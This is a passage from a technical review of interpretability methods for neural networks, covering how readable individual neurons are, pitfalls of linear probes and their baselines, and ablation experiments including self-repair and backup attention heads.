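On this account, much of what looks like polysemanticity is "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts responding to cases related to those it already detects, then to cases related to the new ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call them unrelated.

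Cammarata also disputes the older evidence from image networks. Elhage and colleagues had cited InceptionV1, whose neurons become more polysemantic in later layers, as a sign of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of them were. The network's size and training data hadn't changed, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the difference.

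The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. It changes with the cut-off for weak activations and with what the auditor considers one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Auditors might disagree about whether each neuron responds to one thing or several. When Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations in small samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

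Auditors can also attribute functions to a neuron that it doesn't have. The Titanic neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The auditing tool didn't reveal this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

This reply is fair in that case, but an auditor who keeps looking for a connection between two uses of a neuron will sometimes find one that the network doesn't use. The 82% for random directions shows how easily people find patterns. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

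*Darkness Visible* (2026), a stricter audit, examines every neuron in one layer's MLP and identifies only 27 as individually legible. It classes about 3,040 others as entangled and suggests that they hold distributed knowledge that an SAE might separate. Its model and criteria differ from Cammarata's, so the two shares don't measure the same thing, but the gap between them is very large.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, tried to depend less on whether texts seem alike. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron on a given input and which later parts use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic, and one for Colorado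 had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Someone still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode, but they are comparing the model's computations rather than texts.

### How much the weak activations matter

If a model hardly uses its neurons' weak activations, it matters less that they are messy. Tigges and colleagues tested how much a model relies on them by removing them from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

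An average like this can hide damage to rare concepts. Suppose the average loss is 2, and deleting the weak activations raises the loss by 5 on the one token in 10,000 where some concept matters. The model would be far worse at predicting those tokens, but its average loss would rise by only 0.0005, or 0.025%. The test also doesn't measure what a probe can read. In the example of a concept spread over 1,600 neurons, each neuron's response was tiny, but the probe was still right 98% of the time.

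The 92.2% also excludes the shared expert in each layer, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. By inneratom-ai's count, including it raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together, instead of layer by layer, lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%. That is still a small minority, but the figure comes from one model. In tests on 23 open models, larger ones generally needed more neurons per token, even as the share fell.

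Another objection is that the router may account for much of the neurons' apparent selectivity, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has published this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

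An expert's neurons have no effect on tokens that the router sends elsewhere, so in one sense the router's role makes no difference. But it does matter when asking whether the results extend to dense models, in which every token passes through every neuron. The other studies help answer this, since Qwen3-32B and the Llama models are dense, and Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar.

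### Predicting a neuron from its description

A good description of a neuron should predict when it will be active. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they gave to a separate judge model. Using these descriptions, the judge distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text is an easy comparison, though. Gurnee and colleagues' neuron for "prime factors" passed a harder test but also responded to "International Coven". Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. If the judge misjudges 5% of random passages and the neuron is active on one passage in 1,000, there will be about 50 false alarms for every true detection.

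Two further tests are more demanding. In one, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token in passages where the neuron was highly active. Tigges and colleagues deleted the real activations and substituted the simulated ones, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. In the other, agents used descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

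The second of these partly answers *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post arguing that the choice of test text is crucial. The post proposes trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens that cause strange behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Text written to activate a neuron shows that its description holds beyond the corpus, but only for inputs that fit the description. An unusual prompt might activate the same neuron for a reason nobody has described, and that case is more worrying for safety work.

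### Small circuits of neurons

SAEs also seemed to let researchers explain a model's behaviour with fewer parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by looking for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. Their main task was subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The measure $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs.

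They estimated each unit's effect on $m$, kept the units with the largest effects, and replaced all the others with their average values. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every unit replaced. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone 3.8, and the model with every unit replaced 0, then faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, in which they replaced only the circuit. This should bring the same ratio close to 0, because otherwise the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit.

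Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's output, after the matrix $W_2$ has mixed the neurons together. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE latents still had a slight advantage when effects were estimated by averaging gradients over a series of steps between two inputs. That advantage disappeared with RelP, a newer and better method that holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their current values and so needs only one gradient. With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

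Arora and colleagues got supporting results on two Gemma 2 models, so this finding does not depend on one network. But the evidence comes from only four simple sentence patterns, so the 200 neurons might not be the ones that handle agreement in ordinary prose.

So neurons can be useful without an SAE, but 200 neurons is still a lot for a distinction as simple as whether a noun is singular or plural.

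### A readable neuron and a concept in one neuron

The share of neurons that respond to only one concept doesn't measure how many neurons each concept is spread across. Suppose 200 neurons are active only on French text, and each contributes 0.5% of the model's tendency to continue in French. An auditor would record 200 neurons with one job each, yet deleting any one of them would hardly change the model's behaviour. In another model, a single neuron might carry all of the information about French and also respond to dates. French would be much easier to localise in that model, even though the neuron has more than one job.

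Facts in real models look more like the first case. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons rather than one. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can use them to see how the model recalls it.

Arora and colleagues traced one such recall in detail. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires linking Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model answered with the capital of a different state. Scaling the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the groups' supposed roles.

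The labels fit the neurons only loosely. Of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. An investigator probing for the fixed concept "Dallas" would have found no matching neuron, although both neurons are readable and the model uses them to answer a question about Dallas.

One neuron can still have a large effect. Arora and colleagues changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions by scaling a single "say a capital" neuron. This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron, but other neurons in the same group also promote capitals.

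A broad concept may even be spread across more neurons when each neuron has a cleaner meaning. Among Cammarata's image networks, a small one had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. A probe for "car" would need more neurons in the larger network, much as a concept can split across the latents of a larger SAE.

Most of these studies start with a neuron and look for a description. A fixed concept requires starting from the other end, and Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, develops a way to do this for Python constructs such as the `for` loop. The method generates one set of programs that contain the construct and another in which the same word appears in a different role, for example inside a comment. A third set of ordinary programs shows how much each neuron normally varies. The neuron's score is

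$$\frac{\bar{a}_{\text{construct}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other role}}}{\sigma_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

A neuron that averages 3.1 on real loops and 2.1 on the word "for" elsewhere, with an ordinary standard deviation of 0.5, has a score of 2. Wilam generates the programs twice with different surrounding code to see how much the scores change by chance. The 5% of neurons with the highest scores are the construct's "carriers", and two random sets of that size would share 5% of their neurons on average.

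The top 5% of neurons is a set whose size is fixed in advance, so it can't show how many neurons carry the concept. A better guide is the share of the total squared score that these neurons account for. That share would be 100% for a concept in one neuron and 5% for one spread equally over all of them. But it would be about 28% even if the scores were normally distributed noise, so the share is hard to interpret without a baseline. Wilam uses the same architecture with random weights as its baseline.

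Which neurons the method lists also depends on how coarsely one groups positions in a program, because a neuron's ordinary variation differs from one position to another.

Even if each neuron responded to only one concept, concepts could still overlap in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so many of their output vectors have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Another is that a method for splitting a model's weights into separate parts produced fewer active parts in the MLPs than there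 were neurons.

If Linsefors is right, a probe on the residual stream is still subject to interference from other features. Reading the neurons directly would avoid some of this interference, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen without labels usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

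## When a probe score misleads

A probe trained on labelled examples usually detects a concept better than a neuron found without labels, but it can also go wrong in more ways. Training picks the combination of activations that best predicts the labels, and that combination may have little to do with the intended concept. A probe can also miss a concept that is present, often because the test was too small.

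### Why training accuracy means so little

A linear probe on $m$ activations has $m$ weights and an offset. To fit it to $m + 1$ examples with labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one can solve

$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m+1.$$

These are $m + 1$ linear equations in $m + 1$ unknowns. They have a solution for every choice of labels if the examples are in general position, which here means that they don't all lie in one hyperplane. In two dimensions, for instance, a straight line can split three points in any way unless all three lie on one line. Fewer examples leave even more freedom, so a probe on 4,096 activations can perfectly separate 1,000 such training examples even if their labels were chosen by coin flips. With 8,194 examples, twice $m + 1$, it can still separate coin-flip labels half of the time.

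Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probed six language models for demographic attributes such as gender and age. In one experiment, 70% of the labels were random. The probes' AUC was still about 1 on the training data, but only about 0.7 on held-out texts.

Held-out data exposes this kind of overfitting, but careless statistics can still produce false positives. Hai and Li also ran their whole procedure on pure noise, splitting the same examples into training and test sets in five different ways and averaging the results. Treating the five results as independent evidence gave a "significant" finding 22–37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

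### Control tasks

A high score on held-out data can also mislead when the training and test sets share words. Suppose a probe has to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. If "house" is usually a noun, a probe that recognises the word will label it correctly in most new sentences without detecting anything about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

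They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with about 40,000 training sentences:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes label parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also memorises very well. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of that size scored slightly higher on the random rule (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

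Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may exist only because words are easier to recognise there.

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard baseline, and take a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. The meaning of a low value is less clear. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words.

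*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. A probe based on prompts reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score for real parts of speech. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The ranking was probably wrong because selectivity treats the control score as a measure of the probe alone. The activations also contribute to that score because they contain the word's identity.

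A fairer control would be as easy to learn as the real task. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, work out what this requires, using a language model trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The model sees the first and last positions of the robot but none in between, and the probe tries to read the positions in between. Let $A$ be the real rules for how the robot moves and $B$ some alternative rules. Write $\mathrm{acc}(X, Y)$ for the accuracy when the model's training text follows rules $X$ and the probe's labels follow rules $Y$. Then $B$ is a valid baseline if

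$$\mathrm{acc}(B, B) \geq \mathrm{acc}(A, A) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{acc}(A, B) \geq \mathrm{acc}(B, A).$$

If the probe then does better with the real labels than with the alternative ones, the model must have learned something about the positions in between. For example, $B$ could swap the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right". The programs use both commands equally often, so by symmetry both conditions hold with equality. The investigator has to train the probe twice but doesn't have to retrain the model. However, the method needs a believable alternative world, and Jin and Rinard admit there may be none for parts of speech, since it is hard to say what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

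### Functions that a random layer makes readable

Even a probe that memorises nothing can find a function the network never learned. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) proves this for the AND of two sparse features in a random layer by constructing a simple probe.

Suppose each neuron has a random weight for "French" and another for "about cooking", both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and applies a ReLU to the sum of the weights for the concepts present in the text. In some neurons the two weights have the same sign, and in the others they have opposite signs. If a text is French but not about cooking, only the French weight matters, and the average activation is about 0.40 in both groups. If the text is both, the weights reinforce each other in the same-sign group, raising the average to 0.80, and partly cancel in the opposite-sign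 group, lowering it to 0.33.

| Active features | Average, same-sign neurons | Average, opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the two | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The difference between the two averages is a weighted sum of neurons, so a linear probe can compute it. With 1,000 neurons, the random weights typically shift this difference by only 0.04 or 0.05, which leaves plenty of room for a threshold. Other active features add noise and shrink the gap, but a wider layer compensates. A thousand features form almost 500,000 pairs, and the same layer works for all of them because the required width grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

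A probe can then also read XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is active, because XOR equals $f_1 + f_2 - 2(f_1 \text{ AND } f_2)$. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain Marks's (2024) puzzling finding that probes on language models could detect arbitrary XORs of concepts.

Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal this problem, because the probe does work on new texts. A control task doesn't reveal it either, because the probe isn't memorising words. The problem makes a high score for a combination such as "French and about cooking" much weaker evidence that the model has learned something than a high score for a concept that isn't a simple function of features already present.

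### Probing networks that have learned nothing

One can check for this by training the same probe on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the people's emotions. They had tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests.

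The paper proposes a significance test that compares the trained network with $B$ randomised copies. If $T$ is the probe's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on copy $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four of the copies match or beat the trained network, $p$ is 5/101, just under 0.05.

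The paper applies the test to three probes. The first classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences and the average activation in each layer of BERT. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the 100 random copies, although later layers came closer. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe on the average can probably learn that "awful" indicates a negative review.

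Results were more mixed for part-of-speech probes on 500 sentences, where only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks. The third test probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the randomised copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Those embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers instead raised it slightly, and by the end of the network the difference from the random copies was highly significant.

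The probes did detect sentiment and location in the activations. But much of that information was already in the words, and only the improvement over the random copies can be credited to the model's training.

SAEs have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the description to judge which tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, so the test does not measure what the model has learned. It does measure something, because the scores fell almost to chance in a control where each occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector.

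But the latents in random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. A score that rewards accurate descriptions doesn't distinguish a latent for the word "river" from one for a more abstract idea.

### How much of the activation the concept accounts for

Random networks can do well for a more general reason. If a layer computes enough varied functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, therefore also run the probe in reverse. They predict the activations $h$ from the known quantities $c$ and measure the share of the variance explained:

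$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - Ac - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathbb{E}[h]\|^2},$$

where $A$ and $\mu$ give the best linear prediction. A high value means that the quantities account for most of what varies in the layer. A low value means that they are a small part of it, even if a probe can read them perfectly.

The first test used a simulation with two known quantities. Ordinary probes on a random network reached an $R^2$ close to 1 with only about 100 units. With 1,024 units, the reverse score was about 0.2 for a random network and 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights to output the quantities. A network trained without the penalty had a reverse score of 0.78, although ordinary probes still scored 1.000.

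Their main experiment used the image model DINOv3-B/16 and 20,000 generated scenes, half in an underwater style and half in a Western one. The quantities were 12 coordinates giving the positions of people and animals. They also checked how well the coordinates explained the layer's largest directions of variation, and whether a probe trained on one style worked on the other.

| Measurement | Trained model | Random weights |
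|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, $R^2$ | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse prediction, $R^2$ | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the top 32 directions explained | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The gap in the first row is partly due to the probe's settings. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the random network's score from 0.33 to 0.66. The reverse scores distinguish the trained network from the random one much more clearly. Twelve numbers can explain at most the variance in the 12 largest directions, which was 61% of the total for the underwater scenes. The trained model reached 35% of that limit and the random one 5%. On photographs of celebrities, trained models reached 28–36% of the limit and random ones 7–11%.

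The results were less consistent on two standard datasets of simple images, where trained models had higher ordinary probe scores than random models but lower reverse scores. Kutluozen and colleagues tested only image models, and warn that reverse prediction undervalues sparse features.

That warning matters a great deal for a single fixed concept in a language model. In the earlier example of a million equally common features along random directions, "French" would account for one millionth of the variance, yet a probe for it was right 99.93% of the time. A low reverse score there would not be evidence against the probe or the model's use of the concept. The transfer test is more useful because it doesn't require the concept to account for much of the layer's variance.

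### When finding nothing means something

Low scores can also mislead. A linear readout can be limited to an $R^2$ of 1/2 for a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly, and a linear probe can fail completely when the concept is in the wrong format. But often the score is low simply because the test had too few informative examples.

Hai and Li work out how many are enough. Suppose texts come in two equally common classes, such as texts about men and texts about women, but only a fraction $\alpha$ of them contain any clue to the class. The rest look the same in both classes. Among texts with a clue, the two class averages are $s$ standard deviations apart along the best direction. To calculate the AUC, draw one text from each class. Both contain a clue with probability $\alpha^2$, exactly one does with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise the probe can only guess. The best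 possible AUC is

$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

If the activations contain no information, the AUC on $N$ held-out texts varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3N}$. A test can reliably detect the concept only if the best AUC exceeds 0.5 by enough of these standard deviations. For weak signals, this requires a fraction of at least

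$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted rate of false positives, $\gamma$ is the accepted rate of misses, and $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $q$.

Take an audit with 400 held-out texts and $s = 1$. If every text contained a clue, the best AUC would be 0.76, which is easy to detect. For 5% false positives and 20% misses, the two $z$ values add up to 2.49, so

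$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05 \times 2.49}{1 \times 20} \approx 0.26.$$

For a probe to detect the concept, about a quarter of the texts must contain a clue to it. If only 10% do, the best possible AUC is 0.53, and chance alone moves the result by about 0.03. Even a probe with perfect weights would then miss the concept about three times in four. Detecting it reliably at that rate would take roughly 2,600 texts.

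A larger $s$ helps only up to a point. Even when clues are unmistakable, the same audit requires them in about 7% of texts, because the probe performs at chance on the rest.

The threshold is also optimistic because it assumes the best possible weights. In simulations, probes that had to learn their weights needed clues in 2 to 2.5 times as many texts. Hai and Li recommend almost doubling the number of texts if the score comes from cross-validation. So finding nothing with 400 texts and clues in 10% of them is hardly evidence that the signal is absent. Finding nothing with several thousand texts would be fairly good evidence against a linear signal with $s = 1$, but not against a weaker one.

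The formula for the maximum AUC matched results from real models fairly well. Hai and Li measured $s$ using sentences that all contained an explicit clue, such as "man" or "woman", then predicted the AUC for sets in which a smaller fraction of sentences had one. The median error across six models and four attributes was 0.015. With clues in 30% of 300 texts, the predicted maximum was about 0.755 and the probes scored 0.67–0.73.

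When every sentence contained a clue, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 cases, although $s$ ranged from about 8 to 40. A perfect AUC therefore can't show which model separates the classes more strongly.

Switching to a nonlinear probe doesn't solve the problem of missing clues, because under the model's assumptions the limit on AUC applies to every classifier. In 72 tests on real models, a small neural network did worse than the linear probe by a median of 0.015, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary did worse by a median of 0.068. A nonlinear probe makes more sense when there are plenty of informative examples and the linear probe still falls short.

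### Labels that match something else

Hai and Li's calculation assumes that texts without an explicit clue carry no information about the class, but their own data shows that this is hard to arrange. They took sentences about people in various professions, with no mention of gender, and labelled them by whether men or women dominate the profession. Probes trained only on explicit words for men and women predicted these labels with an AUC of 0.69–0.87, so the models' activations linked the professions to gender. This link did not affect Hai and Li's main results because they had given the neutral texts random labels.

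A dataset's labels may match the topic or wording as well as the concept. Suppose a probe for truth is trained on statements like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". It could separate them perfectly by detecting whether the city and country go together, and it would also score 100% on new statements of the same form. But it would be wrong every time on "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Japan", because negation reverses which pair makes the statement true.

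Something similar happens with real probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested two published methods for detecting truth and found that they failed to generalise in basic ways, for instance to negated statements. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that their own probe for false statements might be detecting unexpected words instead.

Including equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements means that going together no longer predicts the label, but the probe may still find something other than truth. In this dataset, a statement is true if exactly one of two things holds: the city and country go together, or the statement contains "not". That is an XOR, and a random layer can make XORs readable. The probe could therefore, in principle, score well even if the model doesn't represent truth. Testing on statements with a different structure, such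 as comparisons or arithmetic, would be more convincing.

Confounding can reduce a probe's measured performance only modestly. Hai and Li resampled their training data so that gender was correlated with whether a sentence was about a profession or a personality trait. At a correlation of 0.8, the AUC on balanced test data fell from 0.699 to 0.615. They drew each training set only once and the results at lower correlations were noisy, so this is evidence that confounding lowers performance, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

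They also kept all versions of a sentence together in either the training data or the test data. Splitting at random instead raised the AUC by at most 0.011, but they had deliberately combined every gendered word with every context. Random splitting could matter much more in data collected from the internet.

### What to report

The most useful addition to a probe's score is a baseline that matches the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that different randomised baselines test different things, so researchers should state which one they used.

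| Baseline | What a clearly higher score suggests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations carry information about the label |
| A random label for each word | The probe does more than recognise words |
| The same network with random weights | Training made the concept easier to read |
| Trained embeddings with random later layers | The later layers added something |
| Randomly rotated activations, for a sparse probe | The neuron axes matter, as well as the directions |

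Each baseline should be reported with its spread as well as its average. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares directions found by subtracting class averages with two baselines, shuffled labels and random directions, which differed more in their spread than in their average. A probe that beats the average random direction by 0.05 is impressive if random directions vary by 0.01, but not if they vary by 0.05.

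Running more tests also raises the chance of a false positive. In Hai and Li's noise experiments, 24 tests without their correction produced at least one false positive 83–95% of the time. An investigator who tries every layer and several concepts should report that, and either correct for the number of tests or confirm the best result on fresh data.

A report of a positive result should also give the probe's score on at least one dataset with different topics and wording, where the likely shortcuts no longer predict the label. A report of a negative result should give the number of held-out texts, the fraction that contained evidence of the concept, and the smallest separation the test could have detected. A score on balanced classes should come with the false-alarm rate at the concept's natural frequency. A claim that the model uses the concept also needs evidence from an intervention.

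## Interventions that test whether the model uses the concept

An intervention changes a model's activations partway through its computation and lets the later layers run on the changed values. The methods differ mainly in which part of the activation they replace and what they put in its place. Spread-out features cause problems for all these methods. Other copies of a concept can hide the effect of removing one copy, and removing a concept can damage other concepts that share its units.

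### Ablating units

The simplest intervention sets each unit in a chosen set $S$ to a constant:

$$a_i \leftarrow c_i \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero (zero ablation), its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or its value on some other randomly chosen text (resample ablation). If ablating a neuron makes a model worse at predicting French text but not other text, the model very probably uses that neuron for French. If the neuron also responds to dates, ablating it will also worsen predictions about dates, so a general loss of performance is weak evidence about French. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons shows how much damage to expect from any change that large.

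The choice of constant matters a lot. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare matched pairs of true and false statements. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. If $m$ is the midpoint, 3, and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the statement's own value, −2, then setting the neuron to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

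Leaving the neuron at 4 gives a dose of 1, setting it to the midpoint gives 0, and setting it to the false statement's value gives −1. Zero ablation gives −3, so it reverses and triples the neuron's signal instead of removing it. If the average over the dataset were 3.5, mean ablation would give a dose of 0.5 and remove only half the signal. Someone who reports only that "the neuron was ablated" therefore omits how much of the signal they removed.

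### Redundancy and compensation

If two neurons carry copies of a concept and the next layer uses the larger value, someone who ablates them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing all pairs is rarely practical, since the 352,256 neurons in Llama2-7B form about 62 billion pairs. Facts spread over many neurons cause the same difficulty.

Later layers can also change their behaviour after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. (A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities.) They then replaced that layer's output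 with its output on another prompt and measured how much the answer's final logit changed.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, the final logit often fell by much less than the layer's direct effect. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the score of the preferred answer lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, although the lost contribution was only partly replaced. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units and that had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn to compensate.

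Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at smaller pieces. An attention layer contains several heads, which move information in parallel, and Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in several model families, but its size varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Possibly 30% of it came from normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, even if no other component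 responds.

Ablating part of a model can understate its role when other parts compensate, as happens in a well-studied task. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the signal for that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

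Gong and colleagues search for backups by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed. A candidate's score is the size of its effect in the damaged model minus the size of its effect in the intact one. Ranking candidates by this score identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The method needs two extra runs per candidate rather than a run for every pair, but the investigator must already know the main components.

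Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that these components activate only when something breaks. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 60% of whatever the earlier one adds, leaving a net contribution of 1.6. Ablating the earlier neuron removes both the 4 and the −2.4, so the score falls by 1.6 instead of 4, and the model appears to have repaired 60% of the damage. But the later neuron didn't switch on in response to the ablation. It still subtracts 60% of what the earlier neuron adds, which is now zero.

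To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose gradually in four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of other components $r$ at each dose and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

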